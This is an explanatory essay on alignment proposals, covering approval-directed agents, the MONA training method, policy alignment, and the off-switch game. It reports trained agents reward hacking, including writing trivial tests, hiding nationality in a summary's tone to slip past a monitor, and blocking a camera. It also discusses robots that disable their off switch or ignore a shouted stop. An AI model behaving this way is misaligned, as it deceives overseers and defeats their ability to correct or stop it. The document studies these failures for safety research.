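A system that copies Alice will put off her next paper, as she would. But if someone asked Alice whether her assistant should help her start today, she would probably say yes, since people often judge actions better than they act. Paul Christiano proposed building agents around such judgements. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), he describes a person, Hugh, and an agent that estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating. (Abram Demski's policy alignment sounds similar, but it judges policies by a person's own beliefs and values.)

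Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because the agent predicts his ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on a decision that the agent makes in a second. He can also judge very small steps, such as which line of a chess game to examine next.

A designer with a system that could answer questions in ordinary language could ask it what rating Hugh would give an action after a few hours' thought. Christiano treated this as the easy case, and language models have since made it realistic. In a harder case, the agent learns only from examples of Hugh's ratings. It still chooses each action for its own predicted rating, not to collect high ratings over time, so Christiano expected it not to try to manipulate Hugh's later judgements.

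### Two agents at a bridge

Christiano gives the example of an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Suppose the time saved by crossing safely is worth 1, a collapse is worth −1,000, and a detour is worth 0. A goal-directed agent that has inferred these values from Hugh's behaviour gives crossing an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so it takes the detour.

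An approval-directed agent predicts Hugh's rating instead. Suppose it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold, and that he always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent drives onto the bridge. Hugh can prevent this by rating crossing highly only if the agent knew that the bridge was safe. He can also base his ratings on how good or bad each outcome would be, so that a collapse counts far more than a delay. The agent doesn't need an explicit model of Hugh's values, but his ratings have to contain the same information.

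The agents also differ when one of them knows better than Hugh. If the goal-directed agent knows of a safe ford that Hugh wrongly thinks is too deep, it uses the ford. The approval-directed agent doesn't, unless it expects that Hugh would change his mind on reflection. But if the quickest route runs through a neighbour's garden and the inferred values don't account for trespassing, the goal-directed agent drives through the garden. The approval-directed agent stays on the road if it can predict that Hugh would object.

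### "Learn policies or goals?"

Many researchers told Christiano that learning goals seemed easier and more powerful than learning policies directly. In *Learn policies or goals?*, he answered three versions of this objection.

One argument for learning goals was that the simplest description of a policy is often a goal plus a model of the world, so a goal should take less data and computation to learn. Christiano replied that an approval-directed agent can learn goals too. He asked the reader to imagine having to earn the approval of aliens. A simple strategy would be to watch the aliens, use IRL to work out what they value, and help them get it. A capable agent might start with a different strategy and later find a better one, but in the long run it should earn at least as much approval as the IRL strategy would.

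Researchers also objected that data about goals is plentiful, whereas feedback on individual decisions takes a lot of work to collect. Christiano thought the agent would need only enough ratings to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes. It could then learn which outcomes people desire by watching what they do. Ratings can also be easier to collect than data about goals. For example, Christiano had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice.

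The remaining objection was that approval-directed decisions can never be better than the overseer's judgement, but people want AI systems to make better decisions than any human. In response, Christiano proposed having other AI systems help the overseer.

Christiano preferred approval-direction to starting with IRL, even though an approval-directed agent may end up using IRL anyway, because the agent would then use IRL only as a means of choosing actions that users approve of. It can treat the inferred reward function as an approximation and depart from it when it predicts that users would object to the consequences, whereas an agent built to maximise that function has no such reason to depart from it.

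### Whether approval is any easier

The alien example shows that approval need not limit what a sufficiently capable learner can do, but not that such a learner would be easy to build. An agent that discovered a good IRL algorithm by itself would have solved a problem that IRL researchers have not. Christiano suggests that the designers could supply the algorithm as a hint, but then they would have to write it, including the human model it needs. In his headings he claims only that approval is "not (much) harder" than IRL, and his argument supports nothing stronger.

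Different values can fit everything a person does, and an IRL system has to choose among them. An approval-directed agent doesn't have to choose between two accounts of Hugh's values that predict the same ratings, because both recommend the same action. If they predict different ratings, Hugh can settle the matter by rating the action. But the agent also tries to match Hugh's mistaken ratings, so if he would approve of a plan because he misunderstands it, the agent will carry it out.

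The agent's ability to depart from IRL is also limited by how well it predicts Hugh's objections. An agent with few ratings has to generalise from them, perhaps using values it inferred from behaviour. In Christiano's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a system might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, adopt a wrong notion of utility, and end up killing its users.

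Christiano argued in *Approval directed agents* that errors would usually be mild. For example, if Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, the agent would behave half-heartedly and people would soon notice. This argument is plausible for careless ratings but less reassuring if the agent's predictor contains a wrong goal, because an agent that searches for the highest predicted rating will tend to find actions whose ratings it has overestimated.

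In 2016 Christiano asked Armstrong why an alternative to the Bayesian approach would be easier to implement. Christiano's own answer, for approval, was that he didn't expect anyone to find the right inverse reinforcement learning algorithm soon, and wasn't sure that there was one. People who design such algorithms already have some standard for comparing them. Approval makes this standard explicit: an algorithm is good if it leads the AI to actions that the overseer would approve of. A clever AI can then do some of the design work. This is a good reason to prefer approval if the AI is capable enough to do that and the overseer can judge the results.

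### Does predicting a planner require planning?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that designers could rely on predictions of human judgement without understanding planning. Jessica Taylor, who wasn't fully convinced by his argument, reconstructed it as follows. A system could in theory predict someone's plan by simulating them physically, but this would take far too much computation. A more realistic predictor would infer the person's goal and then use its own planning ability to find the plan they would make, so the system would contain the goal-directed planning it was meant to avoid. To trust its predictions, designers would have to understand how it plans, which involves unsolved questions in decision theory.

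A commenter replied that a predictor doesn't need built-in planning, just as it doesn't need built-in knowledge of weather to learn to predict the weather. An approximate model of how people think might be enough, and a neural network could learn one from data.

Taylor answered that predicting a long train of thought involves deciding which thoughts are worth having. If a person solves a mathematical problem by breaking it into parts, the predictor may have to do the same. She thought simple pattern recognition might predict a minute of thinking but doubted that it could predict two weeks. She accepted, though, that a network could learn to plan without its designers understanding how. This has since happened with language models, which write plans and solve problems although nobody programmed a planning procedure into them.

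The safety of such a predictor remained in dispute. Taylor thought a very accurate one would be safe, but worried about predictors that are only fairly accurate. For example, a system might be excellent at planning but mediocre at inferring people's goals. It could predict well throughout training and then occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong goal.

One remedy, suggested by Christiano, is to apply approval inside the agent as well. The agent could perform each calculation because Hugh would approve of that step, instead of because it helps to predict Hugh's ratings. Taylor saw this as a way to make the system's planning resemble planning that people understand. But the designer then needs judgements about a huge number of internal steps. It is also unclear whether anyone can build a capable agent without internal goal-directed behaviour, which *Approval directed agents* describes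 as probably the most important open question.

### When the agent knows more than its overseer

If an agent knows more than Hugh, it can propose actions he isn't able to judge. Christiano's remedy is bootstrapping, in which Hugh judges the agent with the help of another approval-directed agent. Together, Hugh and his helper only have to be smart enough to evaluate the actions of the agent being trained. Once they have trained a more capable agent, it can help Hugh oversee its successor.

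Christiano's *In defense of maximization* suggests that slightly weaker AI systems could look for faults in the rating process before the overseer uses it. This matters most when a fault would do irreversible damage. The overseer could also listen to two agents argue for different proposals instead of evaluating one action in isolation.

Judging an action is a smaller task than judging an entire future. Christiano argued that an overseer only needs to know what the agent knows. Suppose that one of two boxes contains a diamond. The overseer doesn't need to know which one unless the agent does, in which case he has to find out before he can reward the right choice. Bootstrapping therefore depends on the agent's helpers revealing what the agent knows, and on the first, weaker overseers recognising real improvements.

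### MONA: a test with trained agents

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a version of Christiano's idea into a training method called *MONA* ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one action to set up a high but undeserved reward later.

Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts future rewards, MONA trains an agent to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximises

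r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions, so any planning for the future has to come from the overseer's approval. The overseer must not base this approval on what actually happens after the action.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings and gave both kinds of agent the same rewards in the main experiments. In the first setting, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was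 already in order and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and cash flow 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored nearly 1 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and to base its decision on the tone.

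The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect rewards for both.

| Setting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and code | High score on its own tests, poor score on hidden ones | Lower score on its own tests, better score on hidden ones |
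| Loan decisions | Close to 1, by secretly using nationality | About 0.4, the most possible without nationality |
| Boxes and camera, with a neural network | Blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7% | Never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs |

Farquhar and colleagues released the data behind the camera figures, and Heath (2026) checked the data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In a further test, the researchers started MONA with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behaviour. The method can therefore remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

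The coding result is partly due to the judge. In an interview with David Lindner, a MONA researcher, Filan (2025) pointed out that if all correct tests scored equally, the agent would have no reason under MONA to prefer demanding ones. Lindner agreed that the judge probably gave more thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought a human judge would do the same.

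These experiments support the claim that approval can guide an agent through a short task while removing its incentive to manipulate later rewards. They don't show that approval is easier to learn than goals, because none of them included an agent that inferred people's values.

### How much performance approval costs

MONA also partly answers the objection that approval can't exceed the overseer's judgement. Suppose r_A is the reward an expert would collect after the agent's action. The agent then takes the action with the highest total value, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that an agent doing this at every step earns at least as much as the expert from any starting state, and is optimal if the expert is.

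An overseer can therefore train an agent to act better than the overseer does, as long as the overseer's evaluations are good. Lindner gave the example of research proposals, which he finds much easier to evaluate than to write. But the theorem is about the reward the designer specified, which may differ from what people want.

The agent still misses good actions that the overseer can't recognise. In the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn such a move. Filan was less sure, because commentators began to see the point of the move once it was played. He suggested measuring this limitation by training a Go program on a strong amateur's evaluations and seeing how far it could surpass the amateur.

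Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour developers could still detect and correct. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool and then guess the answer anyway, and lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by agents.

Heath tested what happens when approval itself has to be learned. He trained one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour in the camera task and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's results come from a single run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails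 at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

### What the designer still has to specify

An approval-directed design replaces the prior over values and the human model with a description of the judge. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that a formal definition has to specify who "the operator" is and what "upon reflection" means. Christiano preferred a few hours of thought under normal conditions to very long reflection, which might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation.

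The designer must also decide what the judge may know about the consequences of an action. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, which become less safe as approval depends more on outcomes:

| How the overseer arrives at a rating | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
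| Predicts whether the action would help if the agent carried on | Misses good actions whose benefits the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without reporting that cheating produced it |
| Finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a cheat |
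| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They used the second option in their main experiments. When they let a frozen copy of a language model complete each loan decision and based approval on its success, the agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Basing approval on real outcomes, which seems a sensible way to improve a rating, brought back the behaviour that MONA was meant to prevent.

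The same problem can arise when the overseer predicts an outcome instead of observing it. Filan raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, foresees a book that will sell well, and approves, without realising that it will sell because it is skilful propaganda. Filan concluded that an overseer is dangerous if they can foresee a good result but not the bad means of reaching it. Lindner accepted that this could happen, for instance with a prediction market, but thought it unlikely, because he found it hard to imagine an overseer who predicts the future very well and still doesn't realise that the path to it is bad.

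The size of each step also matters because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The coding agent, for example, sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is, as is generally true when feedback can be manipulated.

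Describing Hugh, his desk and a few hours of thought is much easier for a designer than specifying a theory of his biases. But this description also contains an assumption about human error, namely that Hugh's ratings under those conditions are good enough to act on. The agent can't check that assumption by learning to predict the ratings more accurately.

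## Policy alignment: acting on a person's beliefs and values together

When Hugh objects to driving through a ford that he wrongly thinks is too deep, his objection combines a belief about the water with a wish to arrive safely. Value learning tries to separate the two, so that an AI system can keep the wish and replace the belief with a better one of its own. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against this replacement in *Policy Alignment* (2018). An agent could know someone's utility function exactly, he claimed, and still act against their wishes, because it would maximise that function according to its own beliefs. (A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out.)

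Demski set human error aside and imagined a perfectly rational person with probabilities P_H and utilities U_H. What this person wants from an AI with information e is the action a with the highest value of

Σ_s P_H(s | the AI does a when it has information e) U_H(s)

where s ranges over complete states of the world. A value-learning agent maximises the same sum with its own probabilities in place of P_H. Demski called any attempt to approximate the human version policy alignment.

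The two rules lead to different actions when the AI expects a plan to succeed, the person expects it to fail, and there is no time to find out who is right. Suppose success is worth 10 and failure −10, and the AI gives success a 90% chance while the person gives it 20%. The plan's expected value is 9 − 1 = 8 under the AI's beliefs, so the value-learning agent goes ahead, but it is 2 − 8 = −6 under the person's beliefs, so the policy-aligned agent doesn't.

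### Why choices don't separate probability from utility

Another of Demski's reasons for keeping beliefs and values together is that a person's choices may not be enough to separate them. Suppose a homeowner will pay up to 1 for complete protection against floods. They may think a flood has a probability of 0.1 and would cost them 10, or a probability of 0.5 and would cost them 2. Their expected loss from floods is 1 in both cases, so the payment doesn't show which is true.

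An observer could try to settle this by offering a bet that pays a fixed prize if there is a flood, but this works only if the prize is worth as much to the homeowner after a flood as it would be otherwise. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice makes an assumption of this kind, while the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker does not. In their theory, a person ranks events by how much they would welcome each one, and each event E has a probability P(E) and an expected utility V(E). If Q(E) is the product P(E)V(E), then V = Q/P, and Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe Bolker's axioms as guaranteeing such a ratio of two measures. Any change to P and Q that keeps the ratios in the same order leaves every preference unchanged.

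Demski worked out what this allows in *Probability is real and value is complex*, building on ideas from Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant. We can replace P and Q with

P′ = aP + bQ and Q′ = cP + dQ, where ad − bc > 0

provided that no event gets a negative probability. The new expected utility is (c + dV)/(a + bV), which rises whenever V does. If b = 0, this only rescales the utilities or adds a constant to them. Otherwise it also changes the relative probabilities, and the utilities change to compensate. The transformation allows less freedom than the flood example suggests, because the same four constants apply to every event.

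Demski's example is a traveller at a fork. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and charitable city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller thinks the worlds equally likely and hasn't yet decided which way to go. Demski rotates the values of P and Q by 30 degrees, but a simpler change, P′ = P + ½Q and Q′ = Q, gives:

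| Event | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 25% | 1 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Right path in Left World | 25% | −1 | 12.5% | −2 |
| Left path in Right World | 25% | −0.5 | 18.75% | −0.67 |
| Right path in Right World | 25% | 0.5 | 31.25% | 0.4 |

The new columns describe someone who is more optimistic but finds bad outcomes harder to bear. This traveller ranks all the events in the same order and also goes left. They also treat going left as evidence of being in Left World. Demski acknowledged that this was counterintuitive, but it follows from the axioms.

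The difference between the two descriptions matters for a value-learning agent. Suppose the AI has a better map and gives Left World only a 30% chance. With the original utilities, the right path is worth 0.05 and the left −0.05, so the AI goes right. With the new ones, the left path is worth −0.27 and the right −0.32, so it goes left. The AI can't learn from the traveller's choices which utilities to use. A policy-aligned AI doesn't have to decide, because its rule depends only on the combination of beliefs and utilities.

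This problem does not always arise. If the person's utilities are unbounded in both directions, any change with b ≠ 0 would make some probability negative, so the probabilities are unique. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that they also become unique if the theory includes direct judgements about which of two events is more likely. An AI system can ask people for such judgements, so the non-uniqueness result is a reason not to infer values from choices alone, but not a reason to stop separating values from beliefs.

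Rohin Shah suggested another way to tell them apart: new information changes an ideal agent's probabilities but not its utilities. This doesn't help, because both travellers in the table can update their probabilities by Bayes' theorem, keep their utilities fixed and still agree about every choice.

### Digits of pi and alien bargains

Demski's other cases use updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence, even if the evidence makes that policy look worse than another. Policy alignment is similar, except that the agent judges policies from the person's point of view instead of its own earlier one.

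Counterfactual mugging is the standard test case. Suppose Omega, an imaginary and very reliable predictor, asks you for $100 if a certain digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid had the digit been odd. For a person who doesn't know the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Demski imagined an AI that starts with the first million digits of pi in memory. It knows the digit is odd, so it refuses to pay, even though the person it works for would want it to. If Omega approached the person instead, the AI might try to stop them from taking part.

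Giving the AI less initial knowledge creates the opposite problem. Demski considered the Solomonoff prior, which favours worlds that a short computer program can generate and contains no information about ours in particular. An updateless agent with this prior never fully discounts worlds other than its own. Some of those worlds might have a higher prior probability than ours and contain beings who offer to promote human values there if the AI promotes alien values here. The AI could accept and sacrifice Earth. A policy-aligned AI would accept only if the bargain looked good according to human beliefs.

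### Shah's objections

Shah thought the AI in the first case was right to refuse, because if it knows the digit, it should save its owner the money. He compared it with an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how it knows them. He thought that AI should buy the ticket, even though its owner, who doesn't know the numbers, would rather it didn't.

Demski answered that the owner can judge the AI's policy without knowing the winning numbers. An owner who thinks the AI is well calibrated about lottery tickets will want it to buy one whenever it is sure the ticket will win, while an owner who doesn't has no reason to want this. Very little trust is needed, because with a $1 million prize and a $2 ticket, an owner who thinks the AI's certainty is justified only 1% of the time still expects to gain about $10,000. So this objection fails against Demski's rule, although it would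 succeed against an AI that ignored its owner's opinion of its abilities.

For readers who would refuse to pay Omega, Demski offered a different problem. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take all of it. Omega's method is simple enough that the AI's built-in database of theorems already contains a proof of what is in the box. A value-learning agent treats the amount as fixed, takes everything and gets $10. A person who hasn't seen the proof expects $500 from taking half and $10 from taking everything, so a policy-aligned AI takes half.

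One commenter replied that this example handicaps the value learner, because an agent with a good decision theory could get the $500 if the proof were somewhere other than the prior. Demski agreed, provided that the prior still contains enough information for the agent to understand the problem. He said that nobody knew how to build a prior that contained neither too much information nor too little, and that this was why the human prior appealed to him.

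Shah also suspected that policy alignment amounted to imitation learning. An AI can normally do better than people because it predicts consequences more accurately, and Demski's rule seemed to give up that advantage. The AI could explain its plan until the person approved, but this would change the person's beliefs, so the AI would be aligned to something it could manipulate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or shapes what they come to want.

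Demski thought the comparison with imitation was fairly good but not exact. A policy-aligned AI can search through far more plans than a person could, and it can use any algorithm whose answers the person trusts more than their own. For example, a manager who trusts a planning program would want the AI to run it and report the answer. Another commenter doubted that this works, because the manager may think well of the action "tell me the right answer" while any specific answer, such as a particular schedule, may look unlikely to be right. If the AI may choose actions by their general description, it seems it could also choose "do the right thing", which would bring back the unrestricted optimisation that Demski wanted to avoid. Demski promised to try to prove that it could be done.

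### Without updateless decision theory

A reader who rejects updateless decision theory (UDT) can set aside most of these cases. An ordinary Bayesian agent that knows the digit of pi, or what is in the box, has no reason to act as if it didn't. The alien bargain doesn't threaten it either, since it learns from its evidence that it is on Earth. Demski wrote that he accepted his proposal "only to the extent that I buy UDT, which is not entirely".

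The example of the disputed plan still works, because it requires only that the AI and the person disagree. But it shows that following the person's beliefs is better only if we have reason to distrust the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time about such plans and the person doesn't know it, policy alignment rejects a good plan. Demski argued that people would have no reason to trust an AI that somehow had correct beliefs about the universe but couldn't justify them, and might reasonably want to shut it down. Shah answered that he would still be happy with such an AI if it also had the true utility function. Demski's argument is about safety when people can't check an AI's beliefs, and Shah generally favoured policy alignment on practical grounds.

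Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought the choice depended on what probabilities are. If there is an objectively correct prior, an AI should use its greater intelligence to find it. If a prior partly expresses how much someone cares about different possible worlds, the AI should perhaps use that person's prior. A commenter proposed a compromise in which the AI acts on its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what policy alignment would recommend. This would handle the disputed plan whenever there was time to ask.

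### Whether policy alignment is easier

Under Demski's rule, the AI does not have to decide which part of a preference is belief and which is value, but most of its other tasks remain. It still has to estimate P_H and U_H in combination, and it needs its own beliefs to do so. A bad estimate can lead it to carry out a plan that people would reject.

Real people's probabilities are also incoherent. Demski conceded that the AI would have to work out which of them are irrational and which are "real", just as a value learner has to do with preferences. If people can be irrational, any values can fit any behaviour, and the same ambiguity therefore applies to beliefs. The information the AI acts on may also be too complex for any person to have a view about. Demski suggested judging simplified descriptions of the AI's policy instead, but didn't consider this fully satisfactory.

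### Recovering values from mistaken feedback

The opposite approach is to model people's beliefs and correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that models an evaluator's mistaken belief that the hand had grasped the ball can interpret the approval as approval of grasping.

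In their theory, people judge behaviour by features, such as whether a piece of code is valid. Let w_i be how much the evaluator values feature i, ε_i(o) how strongly they believe it is present in a sample o, and λ_i(o) how strongly it is actually present. Then

feedback on o = Σ_i ε_i(o) w_i and true value of o = Σ_i λ_i(o) w_i

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs ε can solve the left-hand equations for the weights w and use them on the right. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child who rates four stories:

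| Features that the child notices, with their strengths | Rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
| Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
| Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

Only one set of weights fits these ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four ratings are enough because the learner already knows which features matter and what the child noticed.

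The method also works with some mistaken feedback. Suppose an evaluator values valid code at 1 and a security vulnerability at −5, and rates a valid program 1 because they miss its vulnerability. If they never notice a vulnerability, their feedback is compatible with any weight for one, even a positive weight. But if they spot one in another valid program and rate that program −4, the learner can infer the weight of −5 and correct the first rating to −4. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true values if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the samples. The evaluator can therefore make many mistakes, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of flaw and the learner knows when they do.

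The last condition is the hardest to meet. A belief model with a single feature called "goodness" fits any feedback, but a designer would already have to know the person's values to specify it. Lang and Forré show that the learner doesn't need the exact belief model, as long as it has a more general one that can represent the same values and feedback without leaving any ambiguity. They propose building it from a large pretrained AI model. The learner would fit the weights using that model's internal representation of what the evaluator saw, then apply them to the model's representation of what actually happened.

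The difficulty is getting the model to reproduce the evaluator's misunderstandings. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this their most precarious assumption and haven't tested the proposal.

Both approaches therefore need an account of what people believe, and they often recommend the same action. If a code owner trusts an AI's security checks, both a policy-aligned AI and one that acts on the owner's recovered values will fix a vulnerability the owner missed. If the owner doesn't trust the checks, the policy-aligned AI may leave the code alone, while the other will still fix it.

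### Whether a utility function can represent values

Demski and his critics mostly assumed that a person has a utility function to find. One commenter objected that this assumption hides an advantage of asking for approval, since people can express conflicting wishes, such as wanting to do something but not wanting to be forced to do it. Demski agreed that this might be an advantage, but he had wanted to consider the simpler case.

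*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption. One objection is that a reward function that adds up a score for each moment can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because what counts as keeping it depends on what someone said earlier. A designer can fix this by including the relevant history in the description of each state, or by using a utility function over whole histories. But with no limits on its form, such a function can fit any behaviour, as Alice's case showed.

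A more fundamental objection is that some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would decide the choice, and it may not. A utility function can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or in a definite order. Some evidence suggests that such incomplete preferences are common. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

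Defenders of utility theory reply that gaps in a person's preferences leave them open to exploitation. Suppose you can't rank job B against job A, or against A with a small pay rise. You might swap the better-paid version of A for B, then swap B for A at the original pay, leaving you worse off than when you started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that you can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one you have already turned down. You would then keep job B, because A at the original pay is worse than the better-paid version you gave up.

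This answer allows incomplete preferences without making them arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, but most decision theorists think it should be possible to fill in the gaps coherently. We can then represent a person by a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable way of filling the gaps.

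A Bayesian learner could estimate such a set of functions, but it shouldn't treat them as competing hypotheses about one true function. If it gave two of them a 50% chance each, it would average them and choose a country for the person, even though the person has no settled preference. It would do better to rule out only the options that are worse on every function in the set and leave the rest to the person. This changes the expected-value rule but keeps the prior and the human model.

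Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences alone leave out people's reasons. We prefer one assistant to another because it is more honest or more helpful, and judging whether an action is helpful involves working out what someone is trying to do and whether the action served that purpose. They propose modelling decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by each of their values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then choose. An AI could use this model to infer people's values from their choices, using Bayesian methods and what language models have learned about evaluative words. This proposal requires a richer model of humans, which is harder to build than the one it replaces.

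The fact that people's values develop doesn't by itself rule out a utility-based theory either. London and Mohseni (*Learning the Value of Value Learning*, 2025) extend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to agents who refine their values as well as their beliefs. They prove a version for values of the classic result that a rational agent doesn't expect to lose by receiving free information.

Incomplete preferences might be useful in the AI itself. If an assistant's reward depends on the user's current instruction and it adds up rewards across instructions, it has a reason to talk the user into giving easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant with complete preferences within each task but none between different schedules of tasks, so it gains nothing by steering the user from one schedule to another. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale, and that an agent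 that stays uncertain about which utility function to maximise may also avoid such incentives.

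## The off-switch game: acting when the prior may be wrong

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved this for a simple game between a robot and a person. The result is one of the main safety arguments for giving an AI system a distribution over values instead of a fixed objective. But a robot with the wrong prior may have no reason to let people stop it, so several proposals keep a posterior and change how the robot acts on it.

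### Why an uncertain robot lets people stop it

The robot has a plan whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, whoever does it. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person.

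Suppose U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting without asking is worth the average, which is 10. A rational person allows the plan only when U is positive. This happens 60% of the time, and the plan is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot gains 8 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

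which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision is free information about U, and free information can't make a rational agent expect to do worse.

This works only if the decision depends on U. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off, waiting would be worth only 5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

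People also make mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability ε, whatever the plan is worth. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε, which is better than acting if ε is below about 31%. If the robot were more confident and thought U lay between −10 and 60, it would wait only if ε was below 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off with a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. They accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

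In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

Now suppose the designer wrongly assumes that the plan can't do harm, and gives the robot a uniform prior over the plan's value between 0 and 60. The robot expects a value of 30 whether it acts immediately or asks first, because it expects the person to approve in every case. If the delay from asking reduces the value by even 0.1, the robot acts without asking. If the plan is really worth −30, the robot still carries it out, although the person would have stopped it if asked.

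The theorem still holds for this robot, because it compares the options using the robot's own beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these beliefs as subjective. Further evidence doesn't correct them, since Bayesian updating leaves a hypothesis with zero prior probability at zero. If the person shouts at the robot to stop, it can only conclude that they have made a mistake.

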